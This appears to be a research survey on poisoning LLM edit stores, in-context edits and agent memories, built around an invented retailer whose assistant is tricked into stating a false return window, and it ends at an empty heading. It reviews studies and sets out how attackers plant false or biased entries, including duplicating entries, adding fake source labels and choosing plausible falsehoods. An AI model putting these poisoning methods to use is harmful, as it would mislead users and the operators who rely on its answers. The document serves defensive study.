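# Poisoning and manipulation of external edit stores and in-context edits

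## What are edit stores and in-context edits, and who could tamper with them?

A large language model learns facts during training and stores them in its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Some of these facts are wrong from the start, and others go out of date after training ends. Knowledge editing corrects individual facts without retraining the model. Some methods change the parameters. Others leave the parameters alone and put the correction either in an edit store, a separate collection that the system consults when it answers, or in the prompt, as an in-context edit. These external corrections take little computation and are often easy to undo, but anyone who can change them can change the answers without access to the model itself.

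Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. *MQuAKE*, by Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), gives the example (United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson). An edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object, here with Rishi Sunak. The usual shorthand is (s, r, o → o*), where o is the old object and o* the new one. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*, by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), defines an edit in the same way, with Keir Starmer as the new object. The new fact can be false. *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, by Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), uses editing as an attack and writes one such edit as (vaccines, contain, antigens → microchips).

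The examples from here on use an invented retailer that runs its customer-service assistant on a general language model. The model's training text dates from when the retailer accepted returns for 30 days. The retailer has since cut the window to 14 days, so its staff store a correction: "The return window is now 14 days, not 30." An attacker wants the assistant to say 90 days. The attacker might be a customer who wants to return a two-month-old kettle, or a rival who wants customers to complain about the retailer.

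The trained parameters, or base weights, still hold the 30-day answer. The collection of corrections is called an edit store, and each correction is an entry. A poisoned entry is one that an attacker has planted or altered to change the answers. Here, an attacker could rewrite the 14-day entry or add another beside it.

### Four designs

Liu and colleagues divide editing methods by whether they modify the base weights. They note that methods that leave the weights intact have little effect on unrelated answers, but handle large numbers of edits poorly and make the model slower to answer. Four designs of this type are relevant here.

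The easiest edit store to picture is a list of sentences. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes SERAC, which adds three parts to an unmodified base model: a cache of plain-text edits, a small classifier that estimates whether a new question falls under any of them, and a second, small language model. If the classifier puts the probability at one half or more, the second model answers, with the question and the best-matching edit as its input. Otherwise the base model answers without the cache. The scope decision is the step that determines whether a stored entry applies to the question. The 14-day entry should apply to "How long can I keep these shoes before sending them back?" but not to "How long does delivery take?"

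Mitchell and colleagues also stored SERAC entries that pair a topic with a sentiment instead of stating a fact. After they added "vaccines, positive", a chatbot that had called vaccines dangerous began to praise them, and "bananas, negative" made it criticize bananas, which it had previously praised. Someone could use the same kind of entry to bias an assistant.

*Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) introduced GRACE, which works inside the model instead. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, and the list of numbers that goes from one layer to the next is called an activation. GRACE attaches a codebook of keys and values to one chosen layer. Each key is the activation that entered that layer when the model answered an input wrongly. The key's value replaces the layer's output, and a short training run (100 steps in the experiments) tunes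 it until the model gives the corrected answer. Each key also has a radius, and later inputs whose activations fall within it get the replacement. The base weights don't change. A manager at the retailer who opened the codebook to check the return policy would find lists of numbers, with at most the intended answer noted beside them.

*WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) is closer to weight editing, which changes the base weights themselves. It copies one matrix from one layer and trains the corrections into the copy, called side memory. A router then sends each question through the copy or the original, depending on how strongly the question activates the difference between the two. WISE trains corrections in separate batches and then merges the batches into a single matrix, so there is no separate entry for the 14-day correction that somebody could delete. *MEMOIR* (Wang, Dimitriadis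 and colleagues, 2025) keeps edits more separate by assigning each one its own subset of columns in an added matrix and recording which columns those are.

An in-context edit is a new fact placed in the prompt, with or without worked demonstrations, so that the model uses it when answering. In *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023) introduce IKE, a method that adds demonstrations built on other facts. "Copy" demonstrations repeat a new fact in the same wording, "update" demonstrations apply it to a rephrased question, and "retain" demonstrations show a neighbouring question keeping its old answer.

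MeLLo, from Zhong and colleagues, combines a store with the prompt. It keeps each edit as a sentence in a search index. The model splits a hard question into simpler ones, drafts an answer to each, receives the stored sentence nearest to it, and revises the draft if the two conflict. Zhong and colleagues tested MeLLo on questions that need several facts in a row, such as who is married to the British prime minister. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, got 39.5% of these right before any editing when prompted to reason step by step, and 19.9% after weight edits by a method called ROME. With MeLLo, it got 38.9% when the store held only the edits for one test case, and 14.2% when it held the edits for 3,000.

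*Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) uses an edit store with models that take images as well as text. Its method searches the stored edits for the most relevant one and uses a routing step to determine whether an edit applies to the input.

### The same path in retrieval corpora and agent memories

Much of the evidence on poisoning comes from two similar kinds of store, retrieval corpora and agents' long-term memories. A retrieval corpus is a body of documents that a system searches for passages to add to the prompt. An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, and its long-term memory is the set of notes it keeps between sessions. In both, as in an edit store, text becomes an entry, a matching step later selects that entry for a question, and the entry influences the answer. The write path is every route by which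 text can become an entry, and the read path runs from the question to the entries that influence its answer. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes an agent's read path, in which the agent fetches a fixed number of memories, adds them to the prompt, and treats their contents as trusted.

The stores differ most in who writes to them. Editing research tends to assume an honest editor. Hartvigsen and colleagues start from errors made by a deployed model, each paired with its true answer, and in Mitchell and colleagues' diagram of SERAC, user-supplied edits go straight into the memory. A retrieval corpus contains documents from many authors, some unknown to the operator. An agent system writes its own memory from the conversations and documents it processes. It may summarise, filter or rewrite them first, as *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning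 in LLM Agents* (2026) points out, so a poisoned memory need not repeat the attacker's words. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) distinguishes three channels by which text becomes a memory, including explicit requests to remember something and standing instructions in the system prompt, and lists missing validation of writes as a weakness of all three.

An edit is typically a single sentence, while a corpus entry is a passage or a whole document. Agent memories range from one extracted fact to an entire exchange. For example, *InjecMEM* (2026) studies systems that log the user's prompt and the agent's reply together.

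Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that retrieval supplements what a model already knows, while editing aims to overwrite particular facts and leave the rest alone. The 14-day entry has to override a 30-day answer in the base weights, but a note in an agent's memory that a customer wears size 42 has no existing answer to override. Experiments on agent memories are therefore good evidence about how text gets into a store and is retrieved from it, but weaker evidence about whether a false entry overrides a fact the model learned in training.

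### Four positions for an attacker

The most powerful attacker can write to the store directly. This might be an employee, a contractor or someone with a stolen password, who opens the retailer's edit store and changes 14 to 90. Some people have write access as part of their job, because the store exists so that people can add corrections. *MAFIA* (2026) argues that direct write access is rarely a fair assumption for deployed agents, because outside users have no database privileges, but that reason applies only to outside users.

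An ordinary user lacks such access but may not need it if the system turns what users type into entries. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) assumes an attacker with no special privileges, no direct access to the memory, and as many queries as the rate limit allows. *InjecMEM* allows the attacker only one interaction. A customer who tells the retailer's assistant that the window is now 90 days can mislead other customers only if the assistant saves the remark in a memory they share, rather than in a separate one for each user. *MemPoison* (2026) describes workplace assistants that extract facts from a shared conversation, such as one on Slack, into a shared memory.

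An outsider reaches the assistant only through text that a user brings into the conversation. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), that text comes from a web page, shared document, email or code repository that the attacker controls. It contains the false fact and wording designed to make the memory writer save that fact as though it were a genuine memory of the user's. *MemPoison* describes the same route for systems that store each user's memories separately. The retailer's outsider might plant the 90-day claim in a supplier's PDF that a member of staff asks the assistant to summarise.

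The remaining attacker is an operator or intermediary who secretly alters the prompt. The software that assembles the prompt sits between the customer and the model. It may be the retailer's own system, a contractor's, or a gateway that forwards requests to the company hosting the model. Whoever controls that software can insert a line about 90 days, and the customer sees only the reply. This attacker doesn't need an edit store. Wang, Jiang and colleagues describe in-context editing as a change made through the prompt alone, on a frozen model, without access to its internals, so control of the prompt is enough. Chen and colleagues consider a different attacker, who edits an open model and releases it for others to download. That scenario fits weight edits but not in-context edits, which aren't included in a downloaded model. Anyone making an in-context edit has to control some of the text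 that reaches the prompt.

An attacker's knowledge is separate from the attacker's position. The *InjecMEM* attacker cannot see the memory store but starts with full access to the language model's internals. The attacker in *Hidden in Memory* can neither see the memory store nor access the model's internals.

### What counts as success

Edit success is the share of test questions that the assistant answers with the injected fact. With the 90-day entry in the store, for example, answering "How long is the return window?" with "90 days" counts as a success. Some papers call this measure efficacy or reliability, and most score rephrased questions separately, as generalization.

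Portability is the share of related questions that the assistant answers in line with the injected fact. For example, the answer to "Can I send back a kettle I bought seven weeks ago?" is yes if the return window is 90 days and no if it is 14 or 30. Questions that use another name for the subject also test portability. Chen and colleagues inject a claim about vaccines and then ask about immunizations.

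Locality is the share of unrelated answers, such as those about delivery times or another shop's return window, that stay the same after the edit. An honest editor wants high locality to avoid changing these answers by accident. An attacker also has reason to want it, because users will soon notice if the assistant starts quoting 90 days for delivery.

A method can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. In Zheng and colleagues' tests on GPT-J, putting a new fact alone in the prompt achieved 99.7% edit success, but the score for neighbouring facts fell to 37.9%, from 83.2% in the unedited model. With 32 demonstrations, that score recovered to 77.0%. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) cites results for IKE on Llama-2-7B with perfect reliability but locality of 0.69 and portability of 0.68. In newer work, Wang, Jiang and colleagues found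 that an earlier system, which learned to choose demonstrations by edit success alone, kept only 41.0% of neighbouring answers on Llama-3.2-3B. Their own system, which also penalises losing those answers, kept 63.4%.

Edit stores show a similar spread. After 1,000 edits to Llama-2-7B, Wang, Li and colleagues measured GRACE at 0.93 on reliability and 1.00 on locality, but only 0.08 on rephrased questions. WISE scored 0.77 on reliability, 1.00 on locality and 0.72 on rephrased questions. Based on those figures, a poisoned GRACE entry would rarely reach a customer who words the question differently.

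Scores with the same label may not measure the same thing in different papers. Zheng and colleagues count an edit as successful when the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one, while Chen and colleagues require a response that means the new object. The retailer's assistant could pass the first test by ranking 90 above 30 and still fail the second by telling the customer 14.

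Attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, which each study defines for itself. One study might count an attempt as soon as the 90-day sentence enters the store, another only when a customer later receives the answer 90. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* scores writing, retrieval and use separately for this reason. If 80% of attempts produce an entry, half of those entries are retrieved for the right question, and half of the retrieved entries change the answer, the attack succeeds 80% of the time at writing but only 20% of the time from end to end. *InjecMEM* also separates retrieval from the effect on the answer, and considers both again after more harmless conversations are added to the memory, when newer entries compete with the planted one.

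## How well do false in-context edits implant misinformation and bias?

A single false sentence in the prompt is usually enough to change a small model's answer. Chen and colleagues tried this on five models. Four gave the false answer to at least 94 of 100 test questions, and the fifth gave it to 76. They released the study as a preprint in July 2024 and published the final version at AAAI, a large AI conference, in March 2026. The scores for false facts, biased sentences and side effects are the same in both versions. The summary of findings in the final version leaves out the preprint's claim that malicious edits are hard to distinguish from well-meant ones, but the paper keeps the comparison that claim was based on.

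### False facts

The dataset, EditAttack, has 868 "commonsense" falsehoods, such as "Boiled garlic water cures COVID-19", and 100 "long-tail" falsehoods that use rare technical terms, such as "Osteoblasts impede myelination". Chen and colleagues got ChatGPT-3.5 to write them by using jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety training. People and stronger models then kept only the statements that were false, and GPT-4 turned each into a triple with test questions. The experiments used 100 of the commonsense items and all of the long-tail ones.

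Chen and colleagues compared three ways of inserting a falsehood. ROME locates a fact in one layer of the model and writes a new association into that layer's weights. Fine-tuning trains a single layer on the false statement and stops early to limit the damage. The in-context edit puts only the false statement into the prompt, leaving out the demonstrations that IKE normally includes.

The models were Llama-3-8B, two versions of Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B and a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model. The system prompt required a short phrase or a single word as the answer, and GPT-4 judged whether each reply matched the false answer. Before any edit, the models gave the false answer to between 1% and 5% of the commonsense questions. The table gives the percentage edit success after the edits, with the commonsense score first and the long-tail score second.

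| Model | In-context edit | ROME | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 76 / 60 | 90 / 52 | 88 / 67 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 99 / 100 | 85 / 83 | 29 / 42 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 95 / 88 | 73 / 58 | 35 / 16 |
| Alpaca-7B | 94 / 96 | 45 / 53 | 78 / 68 |
| Vicuna-7B | 97 / 99 | 75 / 80 | 71 / 60 |

The in-context edit beat both weight edits on four of the five models. On Llama-3-8B, it lost to both on commonsense falsehoods, scoring 76 to ROME's 90. Each score comes from 100 questions, so chance could move the 76 by about 8 points either way, but the gap is probably real. Llama-3-8B was the newest of the five, but one model is too few to show that newer models resist false context better.

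In-context edits did especially well when the question used another name for the subject. For commonsense falsehoods, their success on such questions (portability) averaged 85% across the five models, against 50% for ROME and 49% for fine-tuning. This would help an attacker, who cannot control how customers word their questions. A poisoned entry about the "return window" is more useful if it also changes the answer to a question about the "refund period".

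Chen and colleagues conclude that long-tail falsehoods are harder to implant than commonsense ones, but for in-context edits their results clearly show this only when questions use another name for the subject. On those questions, the average falls from 85% for commonsense items to 53% for long-tail items. On the standard questions, the averages are close, at 92% for commonsense and 89% for long-tail items, and three of the five models scored higher on the long-tail ones. On rephrased questions, the long-tail average is higher, at 83% against 77%.

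Some of that fall may come from how the questions are worded. In one long-tail item, the false statement is about tachyons, but the portability question asks what "hypothetical particles" decay into. The statement doesn't clearly apply to hypothetical particles in general, so a model may not use it to answer. Another question refers to cytoplasm as "cell gel" and asks what it translates.

The short answers also matter, because a model limited to one word cannot add that the statement in its prompt looks wrong. Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?*, used weight edits and related methods to reverse the recorded positions of public figures, then let the edited models answer at length. After one ROME edit, a Mistral model stated that Kamala Harris supports an absolute right to gun ownership, then called this misleading and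 cited a bill to ban assault weapons. A one-word test would count that reply as a success. Cao and colleagues did not test in-context edits, so it remains unknown how often a model would contradict a false sentence in its prompt. The retailer's assistant writes in full sentences, so it might well tell a customer that the window is 90 days and then add that 30 is more usual.

### Biased sentences

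The remaining 127 items in EditAttack are stereotypes. Chen and colleagues took them from BBQ, a benchmark of short scenes about two people from different groups, with questions about which person fits a description. The scenes they chose don't contain the answer, so the unbiased answer is "unknown". In one, a girl and a boy have just joined a maths class, and the model must give the gender of the poor performer. The edit changes the answer from "unknown" to "female".

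In-context edits implanted the chosen stereotype about as well as ROME. Edit success averaged 92% across the five models for both gender and race, compared with 93% for ROME. On rephrased gender questions, in-context edits did much better, averaging 85% compared with ROME's 50%.

These averages come from only 25 gender items and 27 race items, so one item changes a model's score by about 4 percentage points. Some models also gave many stereotyped answers before any edit, which limited how much the attack could raise their scores. Alpaca-7B, for example, gave the stereotyped answer to 76% of the gender questions. Llama-3-8B again had the lowest scores after the in-context edit, rising from 44% to 64% on gender and from 15% to 63% on race.

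Chen and colleagues then tested whether one biased sentence makes a model more biased in general. They injected stereotypes into Llama-3-8B one at a time, five for each type of bias, and asked the model a wider set of BBQ questions after each. Their Bias Score is the share of replies that name a group when the right reply is "unknown". The table shows the average score, in percent, after a single sentence with a racial stereotype.

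| Questions about | No edit | In-context edit | ROME | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 63.8 | 64.0 | 89.6 | 88.0 |
| Race | 29.6 | 29.6 | 60.7 | 85.2 |
| Religion | 68.0 | 68.0 | 79.2 | 84.8 |
| Sexual orientation | 59.9 | 64.0 | 80.8 | 88.0 |
| Disability | 78.7 | 76.0 | 80.0 | 80.8 |

The weight edits raised bias on almost every topic, while the in-context edit hardly changed it, partly because a weight edit alters parameters that the model uses for every question. The content of the edits probably matters too. Every biased edit in the dataset replaces "unknown" with the name of a group, so a weight edit may train the model to stop answering "unknown" altogether.

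An example from the preprint fits this explanation. After a ROME edit encoding that secretaries are women, Llama-3-8B named the husband as the abuser in a couple it had no information about, and named the Black person as the thief in a shop. The edit had made the model more likely to name someone, and the Bias Score counts any named group as biased, even though the answer about the husband doesn't reflect a stereotype about women. An in-context edit doesn't change the weights, and a sentence about secretaries is unlikely to change the model's answer about a thief.

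The flat in-context column may only mean that the injected sentences were missing from the prompt when the model answered the bias questions. The preprint reports how much each score varied across the five injected sentences. For in-context edits on Llama-3-8B, the variation on questions about race, religion and sexual orientation was zero, whichever type of stereotype Chen and colleagues had injected. Five different sentences in the prompt should have changed at least one answer. Scores on the disability questions varied slightly, but this could come from GPT-4, which scored the replies and can judge them slightly differently from run to run.

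The biased sentence was most likely no longer in the prompt when the model answered these questions. If so, the column only shows that an absent sentence has no effect. It doesn't show how a biased entry affects the answer to an unrelated question when the system wrongly pairs them. In an edit store, the scope decision determines whether they are paired.

### Would anyone notice?

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the edits affect Llama-3-8B's general abilities, using four standard benchmarks: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), NaturalQuestions (short factual questions), GSM8K (school-level arithmetic problems) and NLI (whether one sentence follows from another). They compared the unedited model with versions edited with a false claim, a biased sentence or a correction.

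| Version of Llama-3-8B | BoolQ | NaturalQuestions | GSM8K | NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 62.40 | 35.81 | 99.60 | 85.00 |
| In-context, false fact | 62.00 | 36.24 | 99.40 | 85.20 |
| In-context, biased sentence | 62.00 | 36.56 | 99.40 | 85.20 |
| In-context, honest correction | 62.00 | 36.64 | 99.40 | 85.20 |
| ROME, false fact | 61.12 | 35.24 | 99.56 | 84.96 |
| ROME, honest correction | 59.92 | 35.88 | 99.44 | 84.80 |

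The differences are small, and Chen and colleagues conclude that editing attacks are very stealthy. This is believable for a single edit. A retailer that ran its usual benchmarks after someone planted the 90-day entry would see nothing odd. But the three in-context rows are identical on BoolQ, GSM8K and NLI, again with no variation across five edits. They differ only on NaturalQuestions, the one benchmark of the four that GPT-4 scored. These tests too probably ran without the false sentence in the prompt.

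The arithmetic scores are also hard to trust. A score of 99.6% looks far too high for an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, especially one told to give only the number.

Benchmarks are a poor way to find a single false fact, since probably none of their questions is about that fact. The section "Can a poisoned edit be recognised from its text or from the model's answers?" covers checks aimed at the edit itself.

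### A second benchmark

In *EditRisk-Bench*, Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested malicious edits on a wider range of models and methods. They combined EditAttack with three earlier datasets, including the chained questions of MQuAKE. They report that in-context methods consistently beat weight edits on edit success and portability, but their tables don't support this for single facts. The table below, from the paper, gives edit success in percent.

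| Model | IKE | ROME | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 100 | 96.0 | 68.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 69.8 | 83.2 | 99.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 60.3 | 99.1 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B | 77.8 | 87.2 | 99.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.0 | 99.4 | 99.9 |

IKE scores lower than ROME on four of the five models, and almost 39 points lower on Llama-3-8B. The claim holds only because Mao and colleagues class WISE as an in-context method, although WISE trains its corrections into side memory and puts nothing in the prompt.

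WISE stores corrections in a side memory outside the base weights, and its results suggest that a false fact can be implanted there almost perfectly. On Llama-3-8B, it reached 100% edit success, 98.6% portability and 100% locality. Wang, Li and colleagues measured much lower reliability after 1,000 benign edits, so the near-perfect scores may depend on how many edits the side memory holds.

The claim about portability is better supported. IKE beat ROME on four of the five models, for example by 76% to 56% on Qwen2.5-7B, which agrees with the EditAttack results on other names for a subject. In both studies, in-context edits did worse than ROME on Llama-3-8B. The results differ on Mistral-7B, where the bare sentence in EditAttack beat ROME but IKE did not. However, the studies also used different questions and scoring, and Mao and colleagues counted rephrased questions towards edit success.

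IKE changed many unrelated answers, preserving 64% of them on Llama-3-8B and only 32% on Llama-2-7B. But when Mao and colleagues repeated the stealth test with false facts, both models scored exactly the same with IKE as they did unedited on all four benchmarks, with zero variation. A prompt that changes at least a third of unrelated answers in one test should change at least a few in another. This makes it more likely that the benchmark runs left the edit out of the prompt.

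The stealth scores that Mao and colleagues list for Llama-3-8B on biased sentences are identical to those of Chen and colleagues, including the standard deviations, so they are not an independent replication.

### Questions that need several facts

In-context edits have a clearer advantage on chained questions, such as who is married to the prime minister. Accuracy in these tests measures how often the model gives the answer that follows from the injected facts, so a higher score means the falsehood has spread further. Mao and colleagues marked a question as correct if the model got any one of its several wordings right, which somewhat inflates the scores.

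The five models answered 30% to 46% of the chained questions in line with the false facts with IKE, and 17% to 24% with ROME, although ROME had implanted the individual facts more reliably on four of the models. This is likely because the model can read a sentence in the prompt at every step of its reasoning, while a weight edit mainly changes what it recalls when asked about the fact directly. Zhong and colleagues had found the same pattern on GPT-J with MeLLo.

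Mao and colleagues also tested MeLLo and two other systems designed for chained questions. DeepEdit builds the chain of reasoning step by step and rejects steps that break its constraints, for example by conflicting with a stored edit. PokeMQA uses a separately trained detector to check whether a stored edit applies to each sub-question. With DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, all the methods became less accurate as Mao and colleagues applied more false edits at once.

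| Method on DeepSeek-R1 | 1 edit | 100 edits | 1,000 edits | 3,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IKE | 28.9 | 22.3 | 19.8 | 12.5 |
| MeLLo | 47.8 | 45.2 | 38.6 | 33.4 |
| DeepEdit | 59.7 | 55.9 | 51.2 | 40.9 |
| PokeMQA | 70.1 | 62.9 | 55.2 | 46.0 |

GPT-4 behaved similarly, with PokeMQA falling from 69.5% to 46.2%. The better a system is at applying true corrections to hard questions, the more widely it also applies false ones. The relevant edit is harder to find in a large store, which gives some accidental protection. This protection is limited, since MeLLo on DeepSeek-R1 still kept about 70% of its accuracy with 3,000 edits.

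All the stored edits in this test were counterfactual. The retailer's attacker would more likely hide one false entry among thousands of accurate ones, but Mao and colleagues did not test that case. The crowding should be similar, since retrieval must pick one entry out of thousands either way.

### Plausible falsehoods

Mao and colleagues conclude that models accept plausible updates more readily than implausible ones. They compared two parts of MQuAKE, one with counterfactual edits, which contradict the real world, and one with real changes over time, such as a new head of government. Someone who wants to mislead customers might therefore expect a 45-day return window to be easier to implant than a 900-day one.

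With IKE, accuracy on chained questions was higher for real updates than for false edits on all five models, at 55% versus 30% on Llama-3-8B and 39% versus 34% on Mistral-7B. But on four of the five models, IKE implanted the individual facts less often when they were real updates. On Mistral-7B, it implanted 39% of real updates and 58% of false edits. If plausibility made a fact easier to accept, the improvement should appear first in the scores for individual facts.

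The chained questions about real updates were also easier. About 76% of them needed only two facts, compared with 38% of the counterfactual ones, and 2 of 1,868 needed four facts, compared with 729 of 3,000. The models may also have already learned some of the updates, and Mao and colleagues suggest that overlap with existing knowledge helped. Their comparison therefore can't separate the effect of plausibility from the effects of shorter chains and prior knowledge. A fair test would keep the question fixed and vary only the false answer. The section "When does a model accept a false entry over what it already knows?" covers what makes a model follow its context over its own knowledge.

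### Isn't control of the prompt already enough?

Anyone who controls the prompt can make a model say almost anything. Someone who can insert "Vaccines contain microchips" could just as easily insert an instruction to answer "microchips". On this view, a 99% success rate shows that the model follows its prompt, which is also what an honest editor wants. Cao and colleagues make a similar argument about an extra prompt instruction that made edited models produce evidence for a false opinion. They set the technique aside as impractical because an attacker cannot control what end users type.

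The objection is right about an operator or intermediary who assembles the whole prompt. That person gains no new power from in-context editing.

The objection is much weaker when an attacker can only plant a single entry. A customer who gets a false remark into the assistant's shared memory doesn't control the prompt, which the retailer's software assembles from that entry, the retailer's instructions and the next customer's question. The attack's success depends on how much one sentence can influence the assistant's answer when others wrote the rest of the prompt.

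In EditAttack's in-context tests, the edit was a plain statement of the false fact, with no instruction to the model and no demonstrations. That was enough on most of the models, so a poisoned entry could read exactly like an honest correction, such as "The return window is now 90 days, not 30." IKE relies on demonstrations, so its results are less informative about this attacker, who would need to control those too unless the operator's own system adds them to every entry.

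The bare setting also makes the attack look more effective, because the false sentence had no competing text. In the retailer's prompt, it might appear alongside the genuine 14-day entry, several other retrieved passages and an instruction to follow the published policy. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Mao and colleagues report how often a model follows a false entry over a true one in the same prompt. Their success rates for single facts are best read as estimates for an attack that has already overcome every earlier obstacle.

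In both studies, the researchers inserted every false edit themselves. The scores on chained questions include some retrieval failures, because MeLLo, DeepEdit and PokeMQA had to find the right edit before using it. But neither study estimates the chance that an outsider could write to the store. A whole attack would also require that access, so its success rate would be lower than the reported scores.

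### The age of the models

The newest model in the EditAttack tests, Llama-3-8B, came out in April 2024. Chen and colleagues' preprint lists the small size of their models as a limitation and plans tests on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, but the AAAI version reports the same five models. Mao and colleagues tested GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, which are larger but still well behind the models of 2026.

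In *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) used edits to change what an agent does in a moral dilemma or how it judges an action, rather than what facts it states. One of their methods was an in-context edit without demonstrations. They report that editing could steer agents towards either kind or harmful behaviour, on both proprietary and open models. ROME and single-layer fine-tuning need access to the weights, so proprietary models can generally be edited only through the prompt.

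There seem to be no published tests of false in-context edits on the leading models of 2026. The June 2026 study by Cao and colleagues used only two small models from 2024 and no in-context edits.

The older results don't show a trend that could fill the gap. Mao and colleagues argue that stronger models are generally more vulnerable. When they used IKE with chained questions, GPT-4 adopted 93% of the individual false facts and Llama-3-8B adopted 56%, but GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, adopted 99%. On the chained questions themselves, GPT-4 followed the false facts 29% of the time, less often than any of the five small models.

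## When does a model accept a false entry over what it already knows?

A knowledge conflict arises when the prompt supports one answer and the base weights favour another. The retailer's assistant has this conflict whenever a customer asks about returns, because the stored entry gives 14 days and the training text gave 30. Current models usually follow the prompt. How often they do so depends on how well they learned the fact, how believable the new claim is, what else the prompt contains and what they are instructed to trust.

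### How well the model knows the fact

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five models on 450 questions, such as who directed a particular film. The questions were divided equally into three groups by the subject's Wikipedia page views, a rough guide to how often the fact appears in training text. Before each question, the prompt included one false sentence that gave a wrong answer of the right type. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. How well known the subject was made almost no difference for these three models.

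In a second version, the model answered the question first. The next message said that a new source disagreed and gave the false sentence. The table shows the percentage of times each model then switched to the false answer.

| Model | Little-known facts | Middle group | Well-known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.3 | 88.0 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6 | 86.0 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0 | 97.3 | 94.5 |
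| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.6 | 78.7 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64.4 | 52.0 | 43.4 |

The paper's discussion gives GPT-5.5's rate for well-known facts as 94.6%, but that figure belongs to the little-known ones.

Without the false sentence, GPT-5.5 answered 62% of the questions correctly and Claude 52%, so not every false answer replaced a correct one. But even on questions GPT-5.5 had previously answered correctly, it gave the false answer 98.2% of the time when a single prompt restated its earlier answer and then added the false sentence.

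Most edit stores resemble the first version, because the software inserts the entry before the model answers. MeLLo is closer to the second, because the model drafts an answer first. Drafting first may protect well-known facts a little against false entries, but it would also make legitimate corrections less likely to take effect.

How often a fact changes may also matter. According to *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), models are harder to persuade about changeable facts, and changeability predicts resistance better than popularity does. If so, models resist most on the facts that most need updating. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect, but most of the questions in that study were about films and books, whose directors and authors don't change.

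### How believable the claim is

Mao and colleagues could not separate the effect of plausibility from the effect of easier questions. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, came closer by keeping the question fixed. They found answers that a model gave consistently, then wrote or selected passages that contradicted them. One question was what caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. If the model's answer is a boulder thrown up by an asteroid impact, the pull of Mars's gravity is a plausible alternative and a dance party is an implausible one.

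When instructed to ignore a passage and answer from its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% if the passage agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% if it contradicted it implausibly and 33.7% if it contradicted it plausibly. The plausible passages came from existing datasets, while GPT-4o rewrote text to make the implausible ones, so differences in the writing may account for some of the gap between the last two scores.

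The retailer's attacker can choose a believable return period. Many shops accept returns for 90 days, so little in the model's general knowledge of shops contradicts the entry.

### Competing entries

A poisoned entry may reach the prompt together with the genuine one. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using 959 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as a state's minimum wage on a given date. It counted only questions that a model answered correctly without help. A false passage alone led the models to the wrong answer 75.4% of the time. Adding a true passage cut this to 21.0%.

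The models chose the false answer 38.1% of the time when the false passage came first, but only 3.9% when the true passage did. Both passages came after the question, so the first was also closer to it, and the test can't show whether being first or being closer mattered. Many retrieval systems put the best match first, so an attacker who words a false entry to match common questions may also get it placed first.

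The retailer is worse off than these figures suggest. In the test, the true passage agreed with what the model had learned, so the false passage contradicted both. The 14-day entry lacks that support because the base weights favour 30 days.

Genuine entries can also mislead a model. Wang, Chu and colleagues tested true passages about the wrong year, place or person. These produced the wrong answer 29.3% of the time on their own, but only 0.9% of the time alongside the right passage. An entry about last year's return window could cause the same error without an attacker.

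Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open models on invented people, buildings and products, so the models could not rely on memory. The test is therefore a good match for a shop too small to appear in the training text. They gave each model two tables that disagreed on one detail and attributed each table to an invented source. Most models favoured tables attributed to government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users.

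Repetition reversed that ranking. When two copies of a table from a social media account competed with one table from a government agency, all 13 models favoured the social media version, even when both copies came from the same account. When a single table listed two accounts in its heading, the models still favoured the agency, so repeated text influenced them more than the number of sources did.

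In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) found a similar effect with false statements about capital cities. In Pythia models of every size, adding a second copy of a sentence such as "The capital of Poland is London" raised acceptance to between 85% and 97%. An attacker who can plant two 90-day entries may therefore outweigh the single genuine one. The attacker could also label both as coming from the retailer's policy office, since a source label in these experiments was just text in the prompt.

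The wording of the question can matter even more. Fouilhé and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B gave the capital it remembered, rather than the false one, 0% of the time when asked a plain question and 95% of the time when the text to complete began "Of course, the capital of". A success rate measured with one form of question may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when customers use their own words.

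### Stronger models and reasoning models

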